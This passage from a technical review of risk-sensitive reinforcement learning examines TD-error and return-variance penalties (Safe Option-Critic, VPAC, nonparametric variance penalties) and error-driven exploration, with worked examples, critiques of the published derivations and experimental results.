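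The likely explanation is that the values were not exact. With a step size of 0.1, the random rewards keep the estimated value of a slippery square fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which makes the TD errors larger for moves onto the patch too. The method seems to have worked in this grid partly because it is also sensitive to noise in the agent's estimates.

In the second test, two paths of equal length led to a goal, and every step gave a reward of −1. Most states looked like others, but one path contained a state that looked unique. Gehring and Precup used the look-ahead version here because look-alike states make the one-step signal unreliable. With controllability, the agent settled sooner on the path with the unique-looking state, and learning was faster and more stable. A moderate weight (ω = 0.5) helped, while a very large one slowed learning by limiting exploration.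 The preference brought no extra reward in itself, since both paths gave the same total reward. Actions were deterministic, so the errors came from the agent's random exploratory moves and its inability to tell states apart.

The third test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover near a point in random wind. The state had 12 dimensions, and the agent chose among 256 combinations of control settings. Crashing or drifting too far away ended the flight, with a larger penalty the earlier it happened. Gehring and Precup tuned the step size for ordinary Sarsa and used the same value for the other versions, which favoured the baseline. Over 50 runs per setting, both versions with controllability stayed in the air much longer than ordinary Sarsa. With ω = 50 the agent improved a lot at first, but it became too cautious, explored too little and ended with a worse policy than it could have reached.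 Gehring and Precup suggest reducing ω over time.

They also explain why caution helps in this task. One bad action can crash the helicopter, while keeping it in the air takes many good ones. Many sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the agent can put off a risky action and still have a chance to try it later. An agent that survives longer also gets more experience to learn from. These conditions don't hold in every task, because some opportunities come only once and an agent that postpones them loses them.

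Gehring and Precup acknowledge that controllability reflects both chance and poor estimates. They consider this useful because it leads the agent to explore familiar or stable regions first. They write that only the variance in the return remains as the estimates improve, but with the one-step version, the spread of the next TD error remains instead.

They also compare their method with approaches that optimise the mean and variance of the return together. They say those approaches need more computation and don't keep a separate value function, so the optimal values can't be recovered later. In their method, the penalty affects only the choice of actions and never enters the target for Q. But Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent follows, which here is the cautious one. Recovering the optimal values would take an off-policy method such as Q-learning, whose update target uses the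 value of the best next action.

### Options and the Safe Option-Critic

An option is a course of action that can last many steps. It has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For the can-collecting robot, "return to the charger" could be an option. The option-critic architecture, introduced by Bacon, Harb and Precup in 2017, learns the options' policies and stopping probabilities from reward alone. Its critic estimates values, and its actor chooses actions. The actor adjusts its parameters along the gradient, the direction in which its objective rises fastest.

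Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, added controllability to this objective, with squared errors in place of absolute ones. For an option o,

κ(s, o) = −E[δ² | s, o]

J = E[Q(s₀, o₀) + ψκ(s₀, o₀)]

where s₀ and o₀ are the state and option at the start of an episode, and ψ is the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty is squared, doubling every reward doubles the values but quadruples the penalty. A weight that works in one task may therefore be far too large in another.

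The objective penalises errors only at the initial state and option. Jain and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest extending the penalty to every state-option pair along the trajectory. They interpret the objective to mean that safety is handled within each option, so the rules for stopping an option and choosing the next one depend only on expected return.

### What the penalty measures

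The derivation and the algorithm use different TD errors. In the derivation, the value of an action within an option is

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)U(s′, o)

where the sum is over possible next states, P gives their probabilities, and U(s′, o) is the value of arriving in s′ with option o running. The error is defined as

δ = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)U(s′, o) − Q(s, o, a)

The first two terms together equal Q(s, o, a). With exact values, δ is therefore zero whatever the agent does, and the penalty disappears. But the algorithm uses the reward and next state that actually occurred, so its errors don't vanish.

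The revised journal version of *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) changes the definition to use the actual reward, but still averages over next states. With exact values, δ is then the difference between the actual and expected reward, so the penalty covers noise in rewards but not randomness in the next state. The algorithm in this version, however, still uses the actual next state.

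| How δ is calculated | Mean square at A | Mean square at B | Mean square at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 derivation: expected reward, average next state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 derivation: actual reward, average next state | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both algorithms: actual reward, actual next state | 3.24 | 100 | 0 |

The difference also affects the gradient. A change in the policy can alter the penalty in two ways. It can change how often the agent takes each first action, and it can change the errors themselves by changing the values of later states. In both derivations the second effect cancels, because the average over next states appears once in the target and once, with the opposite sign, in Q. For errors calculated from actual next states, it is proportional to

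E[δ∇δ | s, a] = γCov(δ, ∇U(S′, o))

where ∇ is the rate of change as the policy's parameters change. This covariance is zero if the next state is certain, or if a change in the policy affects the values of all possible next states equally. Otherwise it generally is not zero, so the published gradient is incomplete for the errors that the algorithm uses.

A choice at state C illustrates the missing term. Suppose the agent can take the payment of 4 there or receive nothing, and takes the payment with probability p. Then U(C) = 4p, and the errors at A are ±1.8p. If episodes start at A, the objective is

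J = 1.8p − 3.24ψp²

The published update contains no penalty for the choice at C, because the agent has no choice of action at A, so reward alone drives p to 1. But with ψ = 0.5, the objective is highest at p = 0.56. The agent would turn down the payment almost half the time to make landing in C rather than B less of a pleasant surprise. The value of A would fall by 44%, from 1.8 to 1.0, while the return variance would fall by only about 1.5%, since the gamble at B is unaffected. Leaving out the penalty is a mathematical error, but in this example the agent behaves more sensibly than it would if it maximized its stated objective.

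The same group later tried to prove the cancellation for sampled errors. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) includes a lemma stating that E[δ∇δ] is zero, but the proof replaces an average over next states with the single next state that occurred. This makes the two terms cancel automatically, so the proof doesn't establish the result for environments with random transitions.

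The derived gradient and the pseudocode also differ in how often they apply the penalty. The gradient contains it once per episode, but the pseudocode in both versions stores the first squared error and applies it again at every later step. A 200-step episode therefore penalizes the first action 200 times, so the effective weight depends on episode length as well as on ψ.

### Four rooms and CartPole

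The main test of the Safe Option-Critic was a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Reaching the goal gave 50 points and ordinary squares gave 0. One hallway contained "frozen" squares whose reward was random between −15 and 15, with an average of 0. With probability 0.2, the environment replaced the agent's move with a random one. Jain and colleagues trained agents with four options for 600 episodes and averaged the results over 200 trials. The best penalty weight was ψ = 0.05. The Safe Option-Critic agent's returns had a smaller standard deviation than the ordinary option-critic's, and it visited the frozen squares less often. The ordinary agent used both hallways about equally.

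The penalty covers only the first step of an episode, but it could still have this effect because each episode began in a random square. Some episodes began next to the frozen patch, where the agent could learn not to step onto the ice. Avoiding the ice there would then lower the value of heading towards that hallway from further away. If every episode had started in the same distant corner, the penalty could not have directly discouraged stepping onto the ice.

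The two agents also used different step sizes because each was tuned separately. The critic's step size was 0.1 in the ordinary agent and 0.5 in the safe one. The 2021 version partly addresses this by varying ψ with everything else fixed. In a new four-rooms test with 50 trials and normally distributed noise (standard deviation 15), ψ = 0.1 gave the highest average return and a much smaller spread.

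In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and each step with the pole up earns exactly 1 point. Over 50 trials, ψ = 0.25 gave faster learning and less variable returns. The benefit probably comes from discouraging actions in situations where the critic is still often wrong, since there are no noisy rewards to avoid.

The journal version replaces CartPole with a continuous "puddle world", where a central region, the puddle, again adds noise to the reward without changing its average. Over 50 trials, the safe agent visited the puddle less and its returns varied less from run to run.

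### Three Atari games

Jain and colleagues also added the penalty to a neural-network version of the option-critic and trained it on three Atari games for 80 million frames. The table gives the average score over 100 test games, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| ψ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
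| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

With the best weight for each game, the average score rose in all three. The spread fell in MsPacman and Q*Bert but rose from 204 to 212 in Amidar. In Q*Bert, the spread was smallest at ψ = 0.25 because the agent consistently scored almost nothing. A small spread therefore has to be read together with the average.

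The gains are uncertain, partly because each best score is the highest of four settings compared with a single baseline. The 761-point improvement in Q*Bert is about as large as the standard error from the 100 test games. The improvements in MsPacman and Amidar are several times their standard errors, but differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Amidar's average drops to 569 at ψ = 0.05, rises to 925 at 0.10 and drops again to 781 at 0.15, which looks more like variation between training runs than a steady effect of the penalty. The 2018 version doesn't state how many runs the table includes, but the 2021 version prints identical figures and describes them as averages over five.

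In the journal version, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the training curves improved only slightly in MsPacman and not at all in Q*Bert, and that reducing TD-error variance may not always improve performance. They still think the penalty makes the agent aware of variability in the rewards. As evidence, they compare one MsPacman game from each agent. The safe agent ate the power pellets, which make the ghosts flee, and survived longer than the ordinary agent. This is weak evidence, and they call for a more formal analysis of the agents' behaviour. It is also hard to see how a penalty on the first decision of a game could teach an agent about power pellets. The penalty may affect later decisions too, because the network shares its parameters across states, but this effect would be indirect and hard to predict.

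### What the tests leave open

In the 18 × 18 grid, the four rooms and the puddle world, the "unsafe" region has noisy rewards with an unchanged average. This isolates noise avoidance, because an agent that only maximises expected return has no reason to avoid the region unless doing so shortens its route. Avoiding the region also sacrifices little return. In the four-rooms grid, a ten-step detour reduces the discounted value of the goal by only about 10%. None of these grids includes a noisy region that is worth crossing, or a harmful region that produces no TD errors.

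The experiments also place the noise within a step of the decision, or let the agent start right next to it, so they don't test a case like A's quiet version. Jain and colleagues argue that the squared error at the start captures later variation because new rewards keep changing the value estimates. That can happen while the agent is learning, but once the values are exact, the first error doesn't reflect a later gamble unless the first step changes the expected return.

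The two groups of experiments also led to opposite advice about the penalty weight. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω over time when safety is not critical, so that the agent is cautious while it knows little and later pursues the highest value. Jain and colleagues suggest starting ψ near 0 and raising it, so that the penalty doesn't limit early exploration. The second schedule makes sense in a simulator, where mistakes during training do no damage. On a real helicopter, it would give little protection early in training, when the agent is most likely to crash.

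Other researchers penalise TD errors to stabilise learning. *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) adds the squared TD error to the actor's objective as a penalty, to prevent bad updates when the critic is unreliable. The penalty's weight can shrink as the critic improves. *Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (2023) develops this idea by calculating the error with the newly updated critic, so that the actor responds to the critic's current mistakes. These methods treat a large error as a sign that the critic is wrong, so the penalty is supposed to fade as learning succeeds, whereas a safety penalty has to remain for as long as the environment is risky. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) instead rewards an exploring agent for large absolute errors.

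*Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance*, an undated preprint by Jain and Precup, is the most direct successor to the Safe Option-Critic. It describes the earlier method as penalising TD-error variance at the initial state and option. It replaces this one-step measure with the variance of the whole return, and applies the penalty to the options' policies, to the decision to stop an option and to the choice of the next one.

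## Penalising the variance of the return

An agent that penalises only its next TD error can miss a gamble that lies two steps ahead. A penalty on the variance of the whole return covers the gamble wherever it lies. For a policy that starts in state s, the mean-variance objective is

J = v(s) − ψσ²(s)

The weight ψ sets how much expected return the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance, and ψ = 0 gives the ordinary objective. This trade-off comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that investors weigh a portfolio's return against its risk (*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

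Suppose an agent can either enter state A or take a certain 1.5, and ψ = 0.05.

| Option | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 1.5 | none | 1.5 |
| A, penalising the one-step variance | 0.05 × 3.24 = 0.162 | 1.638 |
| A, penalising the return variance | 0.05 × 43.74 = 2.187 | −0.387 |

The agent enters A under the one-step penalty and takes the certain payment of 1.5 under the return penalty. It switches from A to the certain payment once ψ exceeds 0.093 with the one-step penalty and 0.007 with the return penalty.

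As with the squared penalty of the Safe Option-Critic, the right weight depends on the scale of the rewards. If ψ = 0.005, A scores 1.58 and the agent enters it. Measuring the same rewards in units a tenth of the size makes A worth 18, the certain payment 15 and the variance 4,374, so A scores −3.87 and the agent refuses it. The designer has to divide ψ by 10 to restore the original choice. An algorithm that rescales rewards during training therefore also changes how cautious the agent is.

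### Why the best policy is hard to find

Evaluating this objective for a fixed policy takes only the value function and the variance recursion. Finding the policy that maximises it is much harder. With expected return alone, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so dynamic programming can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. This no longer works when variance is penalised, because the return on one branch shifts the overall mean and so changes how far the returns on the other branches are from it.

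Suppose the agent may turn down the payment of 4 at C, and ψ = 0.6. At C, taking the payment scores 4 and refusing it scores 0, so taking it is better. At A, however, planning to take it scores 1.8 − 0.6 × 43.74 = −24.44, and planning to refuse it scores 0 − 0.6 × 40.5 = −24.3. The best plan at A is therefore to refuse the payment, but an agent that reconsiders at C will abandon that plan and take the payment.

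The best action can also depend on past rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal chance and the agent then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of ¼. If it chooses 1 only after a 0, its total is always 1. Under the penalised objective, the second policy is better when ψ is above 2, even though it gives up a reward of 1 whenever the first step pays 1. An agent that acts on the current state alone can follow this policy only if the state includes the reward collected so far.

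Mannor and Tsitsiklis study processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They ask whether some policy gives a total reward with a mean of at least m and a variance of at most b, for given numbers m and b. They prove two results:

- The problem is NP-hard when the policy may use the time, the state and the reward so far, or the entire history.
- The problem is strongly NP-hard when the policy may use only the time and the present state.

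Both results hold whether or not the policy chooses actions at random. NP-hard means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Strongly NP-hard means that this remains true even when all numbers in the problem are small. For the larger policy classes, Mannor and Tsitsiklis do offer algorithms that are practical when the numbers are small.

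The proof of the first result builds a decision process from the puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, can be split into two groups with the same sum. With probability ½, the process ends immediately with a reward of 0. Otherwise, it passes through one state for each number, and in each state the agent chooses to add that number to the return or subtract it. The variance of the return is zero only if the second branch also totals zero, which requires an equal split (3 + 5 − 8 = 0). An algorithm that could always determine whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore also solve the puzzle.

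These theorems concern a limit on the variance, but the same process shows that the penalised version is also hard. If the second branch totals T, the mean is T/2 and the variance is T²/4. With ψ = 3, the score is T/2 − 3T²/4, which is 0 when T = 0 and negative for any other whole number. Choosing between policies at random doesn't help, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average of the policies' variances. The best score is therefore 0 only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and negative otherwise.

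When the variance of the return is limited, randomising between actions can raise the expected return. In another of their examples, one action always gives a return of 0 and the other gives a return with a mean and variance of 1. If the limit is ½, a deterministic agent has to choose the first action, but an agent that randomises can choose the second up to 29% of the time.

The hardness results describe the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier. Even so, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* reports that no efficient method existed for the mean and variance of rewards accumulated over a fixed number of steps, and proposes one. It also describes a 2025 method by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz that replaces each state with a probability distribution over states, but addresses only the variance of the reward at the final step.

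### Following the gradient

Most learning methods give up on finding the best policy and improve the current one in small steps. The policy has adjustable parameters, and the agent moves them in the direction that raises J. With M for the mean squared return, the variance part of that gradient is

∇σ² = ∇M − 2v∇v

A single episode with return G gives unbiased estimates of ∇M, v and ∇v, but the product of the last two averages ∇M instead of v∇v. The estimate of the variance's gradient then averages −∇M, so an agent trying to reduce its variance will *increase* its mean squared return. The agent needs a separate estimate of v, such as a running average from earlier episodes.

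Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor published policy gradients for variance-related criteria in 2012, and in 2013 Tamar and Mannor added critics for v and M. Their variance-adjusted actor-critic, VAAC, learns both from complete episodes. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2013) also estimated M. They used simultaneous perturbation, as did later work, which nudges all the policy's parameters at once in random directions and compares the results. Jain and colleagues class all of these as indirect methods, which have the weakness of subtracting one large, noisy number from another.

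### Penalising the spread of single rewards

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, avoid the problem by penalising a different quantity. Let r̄ = (1 − γ)v(s) be the average reward per step, with later steps counting for less. Reward volatility is the average squared distance of single rewards from r̄, with the same weights:

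ν² = (1 − γ)E[(R₁ − r̄)² + γ(R₂ − r̄)² + γ²(R₃ − r̄)² + …]

It limits the return variance through the inequality

σ² ≤ ν²/(1 − γ)²

The inequality holds because the return minus its mean is the discounted sum of the differences R − r̄. The square of this sum is at most the total weight, 1/(1 − γ), times the discounted sum of the squared differences. Taking the expected value of both sides gives the inequality.

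The bound can be very loose. For episodes that start at A, r̄ is 0.18 and the volatility is 5.19, so the bound on the return variance is 519, but the actual variance is 43.74. It is loose here because it must also hold for processes in which a reward that is high by chance is followed by equally high rewards forever, whereas the gamble at B happens only once.

Low volatility guarantees low return variance, but the reverse is false. If A always leads to C, every episode gives a reward of 0 and then 4, so the return variance is 0 but the volatility is 1.31. Bisi and colleagues consider this an advantage in trading, where a bank has to watch its position every day and a large loss today matters even if tomorrow's gain is certain to cancel it. If only the total reward matters, penalising volatility also penalises changes that the agent could predict perfectly.

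The change makes optimisation much easier, because the agent can replace each reward with R − λ(R − r̄)², where λ is the penalty weight, and run an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm. The average r̄ changes with the policy, but a small change in it has no first-order effect on ν², because R − r̄ averages to zero. Estimating r̄ from the same episodes introduces a small bias that disappears as the number of episodes grows. Bisi and colleagues also adapt trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which restricts the size of each policy change. In the idealised form of their version, no update makes the penalised objective worse.

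### An actor with two critics

The variance-penalised actor-critic (VPAC) that Jain and colleagues published in 2021 keeps the return variance and learns it with the direct estimator. One critic learns the action values Q(s, a). The other learns σ²(s, a), the variance of the return after each action, from the squares of the TD errors

δ = R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(s, a)

The objective is the average of Q(s, a) − ψσ²(s, a) over the first state and action. It leaves out the spread between the average returns of different first actions, which was 0.81 in the earlier example with two actions at A.

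Their gradient theorem gives the direction in which the actor should move:

∇J = E[Σₖ (γᵏQ(Sₖ, Aₖ) − ψγ²ᵏσ²(Sₖ, Aₖ)) ∇log π(Aₖ | Sₖ)]

Here k counts steps from the start, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. At every step the algorithm calculates δ, moves Q towards its target and moves the variance estimate towards δ² + γ²σ²(S′, A′). It then makes the chosen action more or less likely, depending on the value of the bracketed term. Suppose the agent enters A or takes the certain 1.5 with equal probability, and ψ = 0.05. With exact critics, the average update to its preference for A is ¼ × (−0.387 − 1.5) = −0.47. Without the penalty it would be +0.075.

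The variance term shrinks by a factor of γ² per step and the value term by a factor of γ, so the effective weight of the penalty k steps into an episode is ψγᵏ. With γ = 0.99, it falls to 37% of its initial size after 100 steps. This is correct for an objective defined only from the start of the episode, but it makes the agent less risk-averse as the episode goes on.

The theorem has another flaw, separate from the faulty lemma about random transitions. Its proof differentiates the TD errors but treats the probability of the next action, which determines how often each error occurs, as fixed. Suppose an agent's only action at the first state leads to C, where it takes the payment of 4 three times in four and otherwise receives nothing. Its return is 3.6 or 0, with a variance of 2.43 that comes entirely from its own random choice. It could reduce this variance by taking the payment more often.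 Yet the published penalty gradient is zero, because the agent has no choice to adjust at the first state and the return after either action at C is certain. In this example, the reward still pushes the agent towards taking the payment. In general, the update steers the agent away from actions with uncertain consequences but ignores some of the variance that the agent creates by mixing actions.

### Three learning speeds

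The method learns Q, the variance and the policy. Squared TD errors measure variance only once the Q-values are nearly right, and the policy update uses both critics. The theory therefore requires Q to learn fastest, the variance more slowly and the policy slowest, with the ratio of each step size to the next faster one shrinking to zero. Q is then effectively converged when the variance is updated, as are both critics when the policy is updated.

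Under these conditions, Jain and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy when the states and actions are finite, each state-action pair has its own table entry and the agent learns on-policy. However, the proof relies on the incomplete gradient, so the updates may settle on a policy that is not a local optimum of the stated objective.

The best settings in practice didn't follow the theory closely. In a grid of four rooms, the two critics shared a step size of 0.5 and the actor used 0.01. Performance was better when the critics' step sizes were close together and the actor's was much smaller. With a value step size of 0.1, a larger actor step size did better, because a very small one made learning too slow.

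### Learning from another policy's data

For off-policy learning, VPAC weights the next step by ρ′, the importance ratio of the next action. The TD error becomes R + γρ′Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A), and the variance recursion multiplies the next variance by γ²ρ′². Differentiating ρ′² gives a factor of 2, so the actor doubles the penalty at every step after the first.

This recursion measures the variance of the *reweighted* return, which can be large even when the target policy's return never varies. The actor may therefore learn to avoid a safe action. Extra caution may be sensible where the reweighting adds noise, because the value estimates are noisier there too. However, the penalty then depends on which policy collected the data.

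### What the variance critic achieved

The four-rooms test again used a patch of frozen squares whose rewards averaged 0, this time with a standard deviation of 8. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 50. Jain and colleagues compared VPAC with an ordinary actor-critic, VAAC and a temporal-difference version of VAAC. They measured the variance of each policy from 800 episodes and averaged over 100 training runs. With ψ = 0.015, VPAC had about the same average return as the others but clearly lower variance, and its agent took the hallway without the frozen patch. Very large penalties stopped the agent from exploring, and its performance fell.

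The off-policy tests used data from an agent that moved at random in a grid and a continuous square, each with a noisy puddle in the middle. VPAC had the lowest variance in both. In the grid it lost no average return, and in the continuous version a larger ψ lowered the variance further but also slightly reduced the return. The tests used Retrace, a correction that stops the importance ratios from growing too large.

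The tests on simulated walking robots show a clearer trade-off. These tests add a variance network to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. The table gives the average score over 100 episodes and several training runs, with the square root of the reported variance in brackets.

| Robot | PPO | VAAC | VPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 (400) | 1,525 (283) | 1,373 (100) |
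| Hopper | 1,944 (812) | 1,991 (806) | 1,624 (632) |
| Walker2d | 3,058 (1,100) | 3,102 (1,118) | 2,625 (959) |

VPAC reduced the variance by 93%, 39% and 24% compared with PPO. Jain and colleagues say that its average score suffers slightly, but the losses are between 12% and 16%. The score one standard deviation below the average, which represents a moderately bad episode, is higher for VPAC than for PPO on HalfCheetah (1,273 against 1,157) but lower on Hopper (992 against 1,132) and Walker2d (1,666 against 1,958). VPAC is therefore more consistent on Hopper and Walker2d, but its moderately bad episodes there are probably worse than PPO's.

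Whether the lower variance is worth the lower mean return also depends on ψ, the weight on variance. By these scores, VPAC beats PPO on the mean-variance objective if ψ is above roughly 0.0012 to 0.0015. Jain and colleagues trained with weights of 0.15 and 0.2, but those aren't on the same scale as this threshold because PPO trains on discounted and processed rewards.

### Replacing the variance critic

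A second critic adds another set of estimates to learn and another step size to tune. Other methods add different components, such as the multiplier that a variance-constrained actor-critic by Zhong, Wu and Wang adjusts to enforce a variance limit. Sangadi, Prashanth and Jagannathan proved finite-sample bounds in 2024 for a method based on random perturbations. Both descriptions come from *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes dropping the variance critic and using the spread of the agent's own value estimates as the penalty.

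The two measures of spread come from statistics, where researchers use them to put confidence intervals around learned values. The first, the bootstrap, keeps ten extra copies of the value table. At each step, a separate coin toss for each copy decides whether it learns from the latest transition. The copies that learn all move towards the same target, which comes from the main table. The penalty for an action is the variance of its value across the ten copies.

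The second is random scaling, which needs no copies. It follows how one estimate, Qᵢ, wanders around its own average Q̄ over n steps:

spread = (1/n²) Σⱼ [(Q₁ − Q̄) + (Q₂ − Q̄) + … + (Qⱼ − Q̄)]²

where j runs from 1 to n. If an estimate stays above its average for a long time and then below it, the sums inside the brackets become large. If it only jitters from step to step, they stay small.

The agent then caps either spread and uses it in place of the return variance. It subtracts β times the capped spread when it chooses actions and when it calculates the value of the next state. Panda and colleagues stress that this removes a learned component and one of the three learning speeds. In the tabular case it uses more memory, since random scaling needs three extra tables and the bootstrap needs ten, while the direct variance critic needs only one.

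### Does the spread measure the variance of the return?

At B the answer for the bootstrap can be calculated exactly. With a constant step size α and a long run of visits, the expected variance across the copies is

200α / ((2 − α)(4 − α))

This is 2.7 for α = 0.1 and 0.25 for α = 0.01, while the return variance at B is 100. The spread is roughly proportional to the step size, so changing the step size also changes the agent's aversion to risk.

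If the step size shrinks towards zero, the spread between the copies does too. They all move towards the same targets, so at B each settles on the average reward, 0. The penalty fades, and the agent ends up with ordinary risk-neutral values even though B is as risky as before. The convergence theorems of Panda and colleagues require this kind of shrinking step size, but the paper doesn't discuss its effect on the bootstrap. The settings listed for the puddle tests give single learning rates with no decay, which would keep the penalty from fading.

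With a constant step size, the bootstrap does better than a one-step penalty. The spread at A is only 0.09 if the main table is nearly exact, because the TD errors there are small. But the agent also subtracts the penalty at B when it calculates the value of A, so the total penalty at A is 0.09 + 0.9 × ½ × 2.7 = 1.3. That is 2.7% of 48.24, the sum of one-step variances from A discounted by γ instead of γ². Up to a constant factor, the total penalty is a reasonable substitute for the return variance in this example.

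Panda and colleagues interpret the bootstrap as a measure of the agent's ignorance and recommend it where data are sparse. The calculation at B doesn't support this, since the spread stays at 2.7 no matter how many times the agent has visited B. The copies also start out identical, so an action the agent has never tried has no spread.

Random scaling reflects how imprecise the average of the value estimates is, multiplied by the amount of data, so it doesn't shrink towards zero as learning continues. If every episode starts at A, the underlying quantity per episode is about 43.74 at A, the same as the return variance. At B it is about 200, twice the return variance there, because only half the episodes reach B. Random scaling therefore makes rarely visited states look riskier than they are.

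The measured spread also varies widely between training runs. According to the limit theorem behind the method, even with unlimited data it averages a sixth of the underlying quantity, with a standard deviation almost as large as that average. At B, with one update per step, it would average about 17 with a standard deviation of about 15. Panda and colleagues call the estimate consistent, but it is not consistent in the usual sense, because it does not converge to the true value. Confidence intervals can account for this randomness in advance, but when the estimate is used as a penalty, the randomness affects the agent's choices.

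Slow learning also inflates the spread that random scaling gives. If the estimate for C rises evenly from 0 to 4 over 1,000 steps, the formula gives a spread of 133, even though the reward at C is certain.

The convergence proofs show that learning settles, but not that the resulting policy has low variance. They assume only that the penalty stays between 0 and its cap, and Panda and colleagues write that this assumption "does not require the estimate to be accurate or consistent". They add that learning generally need not settle on the policies that the true variance would give, and that the difference disappears as β goes to zero. The proofs treat the penalty as fixed, so they would also hold for a bounded penalty that was largest in the safest states.

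### The puddle world and the wire factory

Only the experiments can provide evidence of low variance. Panda and colleagues first used a 12 × 12 grid with a reward of 50 at the goal and a noisy central region whose average reward matched the rest. They ran each method with ten random seeds. When they added random scaling to Q-learning, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 without a penalty to about 500 with β = 0.1, a reduction of 83%. The average return stayed between roughly 35 and 40.

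In the actor-critic comparison, both substitutes reduced the variance at least as much as VPAC, and both learned to avoid the noisy region almost completely. In a continuous version, they reduced the variance by 40% to 50% compared with an ordinary actor-critic, about as much as VPAC did. Panda and colleagues tuned β separately for each method because the quantities it multiplies are on different scales.

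These tests can't show whether the spread tracks the return variance in general. The noise in the puddle occurs as soon as the agent acts there, and it makes the value estimates fluctuate in the same place. Any measure that picks out fluctuating estimates would lead the agent around the puddle.

The second study is about producing high-temperature superconducting wire with a high and steady critical current, the largest current the wire can carry without resistance. Panda and colleagues used 58,240 sensor measurements from 970 minutes of production to fit a model that predicts the critical current from recent process conditions. This model serves as a simulator in which the agent adjusts a heater's current and voltage. The researchers added noise they designed to grow when the heater settings approach their limits or change abruptly. They trained ten agents per experimental setting for 500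 episodes each and tested every agent on 40 episodes.

| Method | Standard deviation of return, β = 0 | Best result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling | 6.78 | 2.52 (β = 0.01) | 63% |
| Bootstrap | 4.48 | 2.52 (β = 0.1) | 44% |

With random scaling at β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the current late in the episode also fell by 74%, from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes. The average current dropped by 6.3%, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes, and the average return by 3.8%.

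Panda and colleagues attribute the larger reduction with random scaling to the simulator's noise, which comes from chance rather than ignorance. A simpler explanation is that random scaling started from a higher baseline. Neither method applies a penalty at β = 0, so the difference between their baselines, 6.78 for random scaling and 4.48 for the bootstrap, should be due only to chance. With a penalty, both methods reach 2.52, which is 44% below the lower baseline. However, the bootstrap was less dependable at small weights, and its standard deviation rose to 5.55 at β = 0.01.

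The reported spread also appears to pool episodes from all ten trained agents, so it may include differences between their policies as well as chance within each policy's episodes. Those differences could be large, because the designed noise, apart from the part that depends on abrupt control changes, has a standard deviation of at most about 2 amperes per step, far less than the 55 amperes in the baseline. The penalty may have worked largely by leading separately trained agents to similar settings. That would be useful in a factory, but it would reduce run-to-run variance rather than the return variance in the objective.

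The result also depends on how strongly the agent's actions move the heater. Panda and colleagues tested three strengths and then chose the middle one. At the highest strength, the best weight reduced the standard deviation of the return by only 13%.

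## Using error size and variance to guide exploration and learning

Penalizing TD errors or variance keeps an agent away from states that it predicts badly. Exploration often requires visiting those states, because a large error can mean the agent has something to learn there. Error size and variance can also control the learning itself, for example by determining which experiences the agent replays or how much it trusts its own estimates.

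### Two states with the same first error

Suppose the running example has another state, F, which always gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent has never visited F or B, its estimates for both are 0, and its step size is 0.1. The first visit to F produces a TD error of 10, and the first visit to B produces +10 or −10, so the size of the error doesn't distinguish the two states.

Further visits show the difference between F and B. At F, the error shrinks by 10% with each visit and is below 1 after 22 visits. At B, the average size of the error stays at 10 however often the agent returns. A large error is therefore a good reason to return to F, but it soon stops being a good reason to return to B.

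Suppose a second policy, the explorer, receives the size of the agent's TD error as its reward. It can collect at most 10/0.1 = 100 in total from visits to F, but at B it collects 100 every ten visits, so an explorer that maximises error size ends up at B. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent gets stuck watching a television that keeps showing random pictures.

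### A second policy that looks for errors

Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, trained an explorer of this kind. Their method, QXplore, uses two networks that estimate action values. The first, Q, learns from the environment's reward. The second, Qx, receives the reward

|R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)|

where the maximum picks the next action that Q rates highest. Since Qx learns long-run values, it can head for errors that lie many steps away. Each network controls its own copy of the environment and trains on a mixture of data, three quarters from its own policy and one quarter from the other's. After training, the agent acts on Q alone, and the exploration reward never enters Q's values.

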